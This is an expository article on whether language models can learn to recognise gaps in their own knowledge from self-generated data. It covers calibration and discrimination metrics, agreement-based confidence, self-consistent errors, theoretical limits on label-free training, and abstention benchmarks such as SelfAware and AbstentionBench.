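# Can a language model learn the limits of its own knowledge from self-generated data?

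## What does it mean for a language model to know the limits of its knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce likely continuations of text. It answers questions the same way, whether or not the training text contained the answer, so a fluent reply can be false. Researchers call such replies hallucinations. *Self-knowledge* here means a model's ability to tell the questions it can answer correctly from the ones it cannot. A model with good self-knowledge could decline a question, or flag an uncertain answer for a person to check.

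The usual way to train this ability requires *outside labels*, which are marks of right or wrong from an answer key, a person or a program. Labels cost money, and for many questions nobody has them, so researchers have also tried *self-generated data*, meaning questions, answers, judgements or rewards produced by the model being trained. Training that uses no outside labels is *label-free*. It is not obvious whether self-generated data can improve self-knowledge, because the model that produces the data lacks the same facts as the model that learns from it.

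### One question, many answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. The software uses the model's probabilities unchanged at temperature 1 and always takes the most probable token at temperature 0. At any temperature above 0, the same question can produce different answers. A sample prompt in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), lists five draws for the third president of the United States, with Thomas Jefferson, the right answer, appearing twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each.

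Kadavath and colleagues, who studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), treat knowing an answer as a matter of degree. They measure it as the fraction of a model's temperature-1 samples that are correct. They drew 30 samples per question, so a model that gets 20 of them right knows the answer to degree two thirds. This measure can count lucky guesses as knowledge, a problem they credit the researcher Owain Evans with pointing out. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random. The measure works better for questions with a single short answer.

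### Three kinds of limit

Some questions have no answer that anyone could give. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into six groups: questions about the future, unsolved problems, matters of opinion, counterfactuals, questions built on a false assumption, and questions too vague to settle, such as exactly how much a watermelon weighs. Datasets such as SelfAware and the paper's own Known-Unknown Questions contain such questions.

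Other questions have answers that people know but a particular model does not. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines this case. Let Q be the set of all ways to ask for a fact, each paired with its right answer. For a small threshold ε, the model lacks the fact if P(a | q) < ε for every pair (q, a) in Q, meaning that the right answer is improbable under every wording. If one wording works and another fails, the survey counts the fact as known but sensitive to the prompt. Nobody can try every wording, so a test can show only that the model failed on the ones tried.

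There are also tasks that a model cannot perform at all. *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024) lists physical action (changing a tyre), action in software (booking a flight), input or output other than text, and tasks that presuppose a conscious self. The list assumes a text-only model without tools. A model with a browser can book the flight, so this limit depends on the tools a model has.

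The difference matters for training. A model can learn from the wording alone to decline questions about next year's stock prices, or requests to dust a shelf, without learning anything about itself. Missing facts account for most of the difficulty in self-knowledge, because the wording helps less. It may show that a subject is obscure, but two models trained on different text can still differ in whether they know the answer.

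Amayuelas and colleagues start from a grid, popularised by the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, that classifies knowledge by whether people have it and whether they are aware of having or lacking it. The boiling point of water is a known known, and the number of planets in the universe is a known unknown. How to make one's stomach digest food is an unknown known, since people do it without awareness. Gravity was an unknown unknown before anyone discovered it. When a model cannot answer a question correctly, the question is a known unknown if the model declines or answers with low confidence, and an unknown unknown if it answers with high confidence. Training for self-knowledge tries to turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns without supplying the missing facts. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* classifies every fact that a model lacks as a known unknown and leaves unknown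 unknowns undefined, so it overlooks the category that contains confident hallucinations.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

*Confidence* is a number from 0 to 1, either stated by a model or computed from it, that estimates the chance that an answer is right. Researchers judge it in two ways, and a model can do well on one but poorly on the other.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The standard summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE), for which zero is the best score. Computing it means sorting the answers into groups of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

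*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The *Brier score* combines the two. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

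Suppose three models each answer ten questions, and each gets six right.

- Model A gives five answers confidence 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 0.6, and two are right.
- Model B gives every answer 0.6, its average accuracy.
- Model C gives its six right answers 0.95 and its four wrong answers 0.85.

For model A, the gaps between accuracy and confidence are |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, giving 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

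The last column of the table below shows how useful the numbers are when a model is allowed *abstention*, which means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". The scoring comes from *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), which gives 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, which is higher than the score for abstaining only when p exceeds two thirds.

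| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Points, passing below 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 | +2 |
| B: always 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0 |
| C: 0.95 if right, 0.85 if wrong | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.291 | −2 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it passes on every question, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model C has the worst ECE and Brier score, and it answers all ten questions for a negative total score. But its confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones, so a fixed rule that replaces 0.95 with 0.98 and 0.85 with 0.05 would raise its score to +6, the maximum. No such rule can help model B, because it reports the same confidence for every answer.

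An error in a model's *overall confidence level*, meaning how confident it is on average, is comparatively easy to fix. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success at command-line computer tasks before trying them. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points, and the larger GLM-5.2 by 13. A single rescaling can often correct much of such a gap. The simplest kind, again called temperature, divides the model's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Temperature can pull a two-way probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so model C would need a more flexible rule. Fixing poor discrimination requires information about individual questions.

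Some real models resemble Model B. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, after recalibrating each signal. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement across repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but the stated numbers had bunched around the average accuracy. Agreement had twice the *resolution*, the part of the Brier score that grows as high-confidence and low-confidence answers differ more in accuracy, and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). ECE also depends on how many groups the answers are divided into. For one signal, it fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when they used 10 groups instead of 15.

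Comparing two models by ECE can also mislead, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and its accuracy a is lower, its ECE is q − a. A model that always states 0.95 confidence has an ECE of 0.35 at 60% accuracy and 0.15 at 80%. A training method can therefore lower a model's ECE by making it more accurate, without adding any self-knowledge.

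A model may get a high AUROC by recognizing which questions are hard, even if it can't check a particular answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated a predictor that used the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer given. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 with perfect ECE.

Whether that is a defect depends on when confidence is measured. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence before answering, P(correct | question), from confidence after answering, P(correct | question, reasoning, answer). Before answering, a good estimate should match the share of the model's attempts that would succeed, so the question's difficulty for that model is the right thing to estimate. After answering, the estimate should also depend on the answer, so it may differ between two answers to the same question.

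### Where the number comes from

Researchers obtain confidence from a model in several ways:

- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a number or a phrase such as "fairly confident". This works with any model that returns text.
- **Token probability.** The software reads off the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Long answers have lower probability simply because they have more tokens, so Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give a version normalised by length: exp((1/K) Σ log p), where p is the probability of each of the K tokens. Paraphrases remain a problem, since "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability between them.
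- **Agreement.** Draw several answers to one question and take the share that say the same thing. Wang and colleagues introduced repeated sampling with a majority vote to raise accuracy, under the name self-consistency; the size of the majority later came to serve as confidence. It is not a probability of being right, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, though it tends to track correctness. A model can also repeat one wrong answer in every sample, a *self-consistent error*.
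- **P(True).** Show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability it puts on "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, since a capital letter or a leading space makes a different token.

Two further signals require training. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that the model will answer correctly. They call this estimate *P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know". A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

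These signals differ in what they measure, not only in how noisy they are. Ghosh and colleagues asked the Qwen2.5 models for stated confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice to answer or pass. The results barely correlated (between −0.07 and 0.25). Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model chose to pass in about a quarter of those cases. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), reports the opposite ranking of the signals. On 99 trivia questions, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash, against 0.79 and 0.77 for agreement. The contrast is suggestive at most, because each model made fewer than ten errors and agreement was calculated from three extra samples, where Ghosh and colleagues drew ten. Still, it is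 a reason not to assume that findings from small open models, the source of most label-free results, hold for larger ones.

### What a model can generate for itself

A training set for self-knowledge can have four parts: questions, answers, judgements of whether each answer is right, and rewards (numbers that the model is trained to increase). Each part can come from the model or from outside, and the data is called "self-generated" if at least one part comes from the model.

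In the training data for P(IK), the model generated only the answers, and a trivia dataset supplied the questions and the answer key. Other methods keep human-written questions but replace the answer key with a majority vote, so that the answers, judgements and rewards all come from the model. In *KnowRL* (2025), the model also writes the tasks, some feasible and some not, and judges whether they are feasible, but the process starts from 100 examples that people had verified.

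*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest with self-generated data, since its only input is a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. One copy of the model proposes a problem and another samples several solutions. Each solution that matches the majority earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The proposer earns 1 if only some of the solutions agree, which discourages problems that are too easy or too hard. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%. This shows a gain in skill, but the experiment did not measure the model's confidence.

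Labels such as "zero data" need checking against this list of parts. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses that phrase for a system in which a model writes tasks and solves them while a judge scores the solutions. However, the judge starts as a reward model that other developers had already trained, so the system relies on outside judgement from the start.

Without such help, a model can check its answers only against its own output. Chen and colleagues decided against letting the proposer supply the solution to its own problem because the proposer and solver are copies of the same model and equally prone to error, so there is no reason to trust one over the other. If the model's training text never mentioned who won a certain boxing match, the model cannot reliably write a question about the result, answer it, or mark the answer. *Position* (2026) favours training models to be consistent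 with themselves, but makes an exception for calibration because a model cannot compute whether its own answer is correct and needs some external source of truth. Even the useless model B in the example depended on one, since its 0.6 came from somebody marking ten answers. To recognise a gap in its knowledge, though, a model needs only some sign that the fact is missing, and answers that scatter over four presidents may be such a sign.

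## If the generator shares the learner's ignorance, what can its data teach?

Suppose a language model answers each question in a fixed list of 1,000 many times and judges its own answers. Under one possible answer key, 600 of the model's answers are right, and under another only 300 are. The model's self-generated data are the same whichever key is true, so a label-free method, which uses only those data, assigns the same confidences in both cases. But calibrated confidences would have to average 0.6 under the first key and 0.3 under the second, so the method is miscalibrated under at least one of them.

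Discrimination has the same problem. Suppose every answer the model got wrong under the first key is right under the second, and every answer it got right is wrong. Any method that beats guessing under the first key then does worse than guessing under the second. For example, an AUROC of 0.8 becomes 0.2.

Therefore, no label-free method can have a guarantee that holds whatever the facts are. The argument establishes only that, because it treats both keys as equally possible for the same model, which they usually aren't. A model answers "Paris" because that answer appeared in its training text, and it appeared there because Paris is the capital of France. If another key were true, the text would have been different, and so would the model. The argument applies fully only to facts that left no trace in the training text, such as a private person's birthday, which could fall on any date without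 changing a single parameter. A method needs some assumption that ties the model's behaviour to the truth to get calibrated confidence from self-generated data.

### What scattered answers prove

A gap in a model's knowledge is a fact about the model. If a model doesn't know a person's birthday, its samples cannot supply the date, but they are good evidence of how the model behaves when someone asks for it.

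Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model of about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A person has one birthday, so at least two of these dates are wrong, and nobody needs the real date to see that. (It is in autumn, so all three were.)

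The same reasoning works for any question with exactly one right answer. Whichever answer key is true, the share of a model's samples that are right cannot exceed the share that give its most common answer, which is its agreement. If the most common answer makes up 20% of the samples, the model knows the answer to degree 0.2 at most, in Kadavath and colleagues' sense of knowing by degrees. The second answer key can therefore make the model's accuracy on a question lower than its agreement, even zero, but never higher. Scattered answers justify low confidence under every key, but agreement alone does not justify high confidence.

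This reasoning requires that the answers exclude one another, so "7" and "an odd number" don't count as scatter. The limit also applies only to a single answer drawn at random. The most common answer can be right every time, even if it makes up a small share of the samples.

### The gap that more samples cannot close

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* expresses the needed assumption as an inequality. Let C be the confidence in an answer, and let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let S be the answer's agreement, here the probability that a fresh answer from the same model matches it. Among answers with confidence C, the average accuracy is E[Z | C] and the average agreement is E[S | C]. Adding and subtracting the average agreement gives

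E[Z | C] − C = (E[S | C] − C) + (E[Z | C] − E[S | C]).

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

The gap between confidence and correctness is at most the gap between confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and correctness.

Suppose a model gives a group of answers 0.95 confidence, while their agreement is 0.8 and 60% of them are right. The model is overconfident by 0.35, because its confidence exceeds agreement by 0.15 and agreement exceeds accuracy by 0.2. Label-free training can lower confidence to 0.8, which closes the first gap but leaves the model overconfident by 0.2.

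Drawing more samples does not close the gap between an agreement of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.6. It only makes the estimate of agreement more precise, reducing the standard error from about 0.13 with ten samples to about 0.013 with a thousand. The paper proves that, for its own label-free method, the first term shrinks towards zero as the number of unlabelled questions grows. It does not prove this for the second term, and it warns that a model's consistent errors will carry over into the learned confidence.

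The inequality only gives an upper bound on the gap, and lowering the bound doesn't always lower the gap. If the model had started with a confidence of 0.6, it would have been calibrated by luck. Training it towards agreement would then raise its confidence to 0.8 and make it overconfident.

The second term also helps explain why *Position* makes an exception for calibration. Many of its other training goals need only the model's own outputs. For instance, training to reduce sycophancy (a drift towards whatever the user believes) compares the model's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. The goal for calibration compares a stated confidence q with (1/N) Σ aᵢ, where aᵢ is 1 if the i-th sampled answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model can produce everything in that expression except aᵢ. Label-free training replaces aᵢ with something computable,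 most often whether the i-th answer matches the others, and the second term of the inequality is the error this substitution introduces.

That cost is highest for self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. Compare three questions, with ten sampled answers each:

| What the model has learned | Ten sampled answers | Share of the most common answer | Share right |
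|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the fact | Ten different dates | 0.1 | 0 or 0.1 |
| The right answer | The right answer ten times | 1 | 1 |
| A common misconception | One wrong answer ten times | 1 | 0 |

Agreement identifies the first case but is the same in the other two, so a method that trains confidence on agreement will teach the model to be certain in both. Using a majority vote as the answer key is worse, because it marks the misconception as right and rewards the model for repeating it.

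Such errors can come from misconceptions in the training text or from a weakness in the model itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1. One of the two wrong answers must have come up at least five times, so agreement was at least 0.5 while accuracy was zero. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly, so in this case a different method revealed an error that repeated sampling had not.

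### Why agreement might track truth

The second term would be small if a model's agreement tended to match its accuracy. There is reason to expect this match in base models, which are trained only to predict text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, trace the match to how this training works.

Training penalises a base model by −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on some kind of question the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, summed over all wordings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Leaving aside how the model divides the rest of its probability, the average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. If the model lowered 0.7 to 0.6, the penalty would fall to about 0.673. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, so it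 should remove the mismatch. Nobody has to mark the model's answers, because the training text supplies the answers to compare them with.

However, a model generates its first word before the rest of its answer. To make "Paris" less likely in every possible wording, it must be able to estimate roughly, from the start, how likely it is to answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that agreement will match accuracy when a base model can estimate, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it can't tell which answer is right.

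They fully prove one step of this account, that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment like the one from 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce its penalty. They prove only weaker claims for the other two steps, which are that training finds all the easy adjustments and that these adjustments are easy for a model that can foresee its own answers. The mechanism as a whole is therefore a conjecture, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

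Checking the condition requires no labels, only the model and a list of questions. This is consistent with the two-keys argument because the theory assumes that the model learned from text drawn from the same source as the questions and their true answers, so training has already favoured one key. Where the text is wrong, the same mechanism would calibrate the model to the text rather than to the truth.

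The experiments cover more than 650 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from families that include Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The researchers measured a model's confidence on each question by how much its 50 answers agreed. Two of the datasets contain mathematics problems and two contain factual questions, including a set chosen to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in almost every case, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error showed no relation to accuracy, since a small base model knows less than a large one but its answers also agree less often.

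Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition itself by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of its model's final answers to a grade-school math problem from the problem alone. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated.

The theory covers only training with the −log p penalty, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reward-based training, which chat models usually go through. Rewarding the best answer pushes probability towards that answer, however often it is wrong. One comparison tested three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained with the −log p penalty, were better calibrated than a third version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

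Reasoning before the answer also breaks the link, because the model usually can't foresee the result of a calculation it has yet to do. The error can then go the other way, with agreement understating accuracy. When base models reasoned step by step through grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often won only a weak plurality. Scattered answers from a model that reasons therefore prove that many single attempts fail, but the most common answer may still be right.

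A separate experiment supports the first of these two breaks. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the options A to D, not by repeated sampling. Averaged over the six models, ECE rose from 0.06 for the base versions to 0.19 for the tuned ones, and to 0.22 when the prompt also used the chat format. Tuning alone raised accuracy by about four percentage points. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.06 to 0.11, and Gemma 3 4B from 0.06 to 0.42.

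Kalai and colleagues add that the benchmarks developers use to compare models encourage overconfidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The 2-point penalty in the earlier example corresponds to t = 2/3, and at t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points.

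The evidence that agreement tracks truth is strongest for base models that answer directly. But many label-free training methods start from models that have been through later stages of training, which are also the models people mostly use.

### Producing an answer and judging one

A model can also judge answers, and if judging them is easier than producing them, its judgments may contain information that its answers lack. *Position* notes that self-improvement relies on this difference. For example, checking a factorisation only takes multiplication, which is much easier than finding the factors. The advantage is harder to see for a birthday, because recognising the right date requires knowing the same fact as producing it.

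Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two abilities. Their judging task mixes true statements from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, with an equal number of false ones picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the base model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

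Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_judge is the share of statements misjudged, and |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and in the training text. It should be small after pretraining because otherwise a simple rescaling would lower the penalty, which is the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues give.

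A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the judge misjudges a quarter of the statements and δ is negligible, at least 49% of the model's responses are false.

The factor of 2 mostly converts one error scale into the other, since someone who guesses gets half of a true-or-false test wrong but nearly everything wrong when choosing among 365 dates. The bound also works in only one direction. A calibrated model that judges poorly must also produce many errors, so one that produces few errors must judge well. But when err_judge is zero, the bound puts no limit on err. It therefore allows for a model that judges well and produces badly, but doesn't show that one exists.

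The proof also does not cover the kind of judging that self-training uses. Its judge is a cut-off on the base model's own probabilities, not a model that answers a yes-or-no question, so the result does not directly apply to P(True). The proof also uses random errors, whereas a model that judges its own output has to judge the errors to which it assigns the highest probability. If a model gives the same wrong birthday almost every time, that birthday has a probability close to 1, far above the cut-off of 1/364, and the judge in the proof would always accept it.

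A yes-or-no question may draw on something other than those probabilities, but it introduces its own bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models the same answers both as the model's own earlier reply and as a suggestion from the user. P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Judgements generated in the usual chat format are therefore likely to start out too favourable.

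*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much has not been seen at all. This sets a minimum error rate for a base model, but it doesn't affect whether anyone could recognise the errors. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability over 365 dates. Almost every answer it gives is wrong, but its answers vary when it is asked repeatedly, and that variation makes the errors recognisable.

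The errors are also inevitable only for base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a database of known answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system has a large δ because it no longer reproduces the distribution of its training text, but this narrow kind of miscalibration does not prevent it from stating its confidence accurately.

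### What true statements alone can teach

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any procedure could learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one as the real world and shows the detector its true statements one at a time, in any order, with each appearing eventually. The detector can check whether a given statement is true in each possible world and whether the language model would produce it. It has unlimited computing power but gets no feedback on its guesses. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always judges correctly whether the language model produces any false statement.

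A theorem shows that a detector given only true statements can learn to recognize false ones exactly when it could work out which possible world is the real one. This is an older problem, which psychologists study when they ask how a child can learn a grammar from correct sentences only. Mathematicians have known since the work of E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin that it can't be solved for most collections of worlds. The difficulty is that some possible worlds contain every true statement and additional false ones, so no true example can rule them out.

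The paper illustrates this with the sets of multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on, but this case is easy because the smallest number shown so far eventually identifies the set. A better example is a numbered series of statements. In world 50 only the first 50 are true, in world 51 only the first 51, and so on. In one further world, all of them are true. A language model that produces every statement in the series makes no errors in that last world and hallucinates in all the others. An adversary who alternates between showing new statements and repeating old ones for long stretches can keep any detector changing its verdict forever.

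Labelled false statements remove this problem. If the detector eventually sees every statement correctly labelled as true or false, it only has to check whether the model produces one labelled false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable list of worlds, and they take it as support for training on human feedback. Their result does not show how many false examples a detector needs, or what happens when some labels are wrong. Both questions matter for self-generated data, because a model that labels its own statements will get some of them wrong.

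The impossibility result concerns a perfect verdict on a model's entire output against a worst-case adversary. Being right on 70% of the answers given with 0.7 confidence is a much more modest goal. The result also depends on some possible worlds containing others, so that everything true in one is also true in another. Worlds that differ only about a birthday don't contain one another, because each true date makes 364 others false. When no possible world contains another, true examples are enough for the detector, because every wrong candidate lacks some true statement that will eventually appear among them. The same exclusivity makes scattered answers informative.

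But the setting also makes the generous assumption that every true statement will eventually appear, whereas a fact missing from the training text never does.

### Pairs of real answers

Another difficulty with inferring ignorance from varied answers is that some questions have many good answers. A model asked about a digit of π might reply "that is 7" or "sure, it's an odd number". If it spreads its probability over many replies, it may not know the digit, or it may know many ways to reply. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases by training a model on pairs of independent real answers to each question and showing it the first answer while it predicts the second. Seeing the first answer helps only if the model doesn't already know how people answer, because then it can copy from that answer.

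A coin toss illustrates the measure. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 because it knows the coin is fair. After seeing one toss land heads, it still predicts 0.5 for the next. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the model can't tell which. It again predicts 0.5 for the first toss, but after seeing heads it should raise its prediction for the second to 0.82. Johnson and colleagues divide the first prediction by the second to get a confidence score, which is 1 for the fair coin and about 0.61 for the unknown one. They also multiply the first prediction by the increase, which for the unknown coin gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. This equals the average squared error of the model's first prediction, since the true chance of heads is 0.4 away from 0.5 in either case.

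They prove that this holds in general. If a model is calibrated at predicting pairs, its predictions show how far, on average, its probabilities for single answers are from the true ones. If it gives only answers that score above 0.95, at most 5% of its responses will be ones that the real source would never give.

They tested this on small models built for the purpose. One, a language model with 19 million parameters, was trained on true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than late ones. When asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model assigned "sure, that's six" about four times as much probability when the first answer was that same sentence, for a score of 0.25. Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements at each score was usually slightly below the theory's limit. The exceptions came from imperfect calibration, which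 pushed some scores above 1, and occasionally to 10,000 or more when the first answer was garbled.

The other main test used small photographs, some of them ambiguous, that more than 50 people had labelled. The model had to predict how people's labels would divide and estimate its own squared error. The best version trained on pairs lost no accuracy, and its error estimates had a calibration error of 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the best of five other methods. On a harder variant with scrambled images, the figures were 0.011 and 0.089.

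Nobody marks answers as right or wrong in this method, so strictly speaking it uses no outside labels. It does use outside information, because both answers in each pair come from the process the model is trying to learn. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may not exist for every dataset, and most text offers only one answer to each question it raises.

If the model writes both answers in a pair, the method measures how well the model predicts its own behaviour rather than its knowledge of the answer. When a model can predict the distribution of its own answers, seeing the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second, so it scores close to 1 on every question, including the birthday it has never seen. If it can't predict that distribution, its score falls, but only because it is bad at predicting itself. Pairs of real answers work because two people who both know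 the digit agree for a reason that lies outside the model.

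## How is a model's awareness of its ignorance measured, and how well do models do?

A test of self-knowledge has to establish whether a model can answer a question, then compare that with what the model does when asked. The model's response is fairly easy to record, but its ability is harder to establish. Some researchers use questions that nobody can answer, some grade the tested model's answers, and some have the model classify which tasks it can do.

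### Questions that nobody can answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built an early test called SelfAware. They collected 2,858 questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. They sorted a sample of 100 into five categories: matters of taste (27%), questions without a scientific consensus (25%), philosophical puzzles (23%), speculation about the future (15%) and sums with too many variables (10%). They then added 2,337 answerable questions on similar subjects from existing datasets. They counted a reply as uncertain if part of it closely resembled a sentence on a list of expressions of uncertainty.

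The score is F1, which rewards a model for flagging unanswerable questions and penalises it for flagging answerable ones. If TP is the number of unanswerable questions the model flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of answerable questions it flags by mistake, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The researchers tested 20 models, including the GPT-3, InstructGPT and LLaMA families. Larger models generally scored higher, and so did models tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4 reached 75.5%, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%. GPT-4 and the volunteers were each tested on only 100 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

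Another problem is that SelfAware labels a question as answerable if Wikipedia has the answer, whether or not the model knows it. GPT-4 got only 42.6% of those questions right. A model with GPT-4's knowledge and perfect self-knowledge would decline every unanswerable question, and also the 57.4% of answerable ones that it would get wrong. On the full dataset, the test would count 1,032 of these refusals as correct and about 1,340 as mistakes, giving the model an F1 of 61%, well below GPT-4's own score.

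The Known-Unknown Questions dataset, by Amayuelas and colleagues, follows the same design on a larger scale. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 unknown questions, each with an explanation of why nobody has the answer, and the researchers matched them with 3,447 known questions from the same datasets that SelfAware uses. Besides F1, they report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a model misses unknown questions as often as it wrongly flags known ones. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.76 and an equal error rate of 25%. The chat versions of Llama 2 had F1 scores of 0.74 with 7 billion parameters, 0.55 with 13 billion and 0.72 with 70 billion.

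Fine-tuning on these questions raised the 13-billion-parameter chat model to 0.79, above GPT-4, and its F1 on SelfAware from 0.47 to 0.74. Base models improved after about 256 training examples and chat models after about 512. A model could hardly have learned which facts it lacks from so few examples. It more likely learned to recognise unanswerable questions by their wording, which requires no information about its own gaps.

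*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, concern events after the model's training, or leave out something essential. For instance, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers created more questions with missing information by deleting everything before the final question in existing mathematics and science problems. Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each reply abstains, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the tested model abstained.

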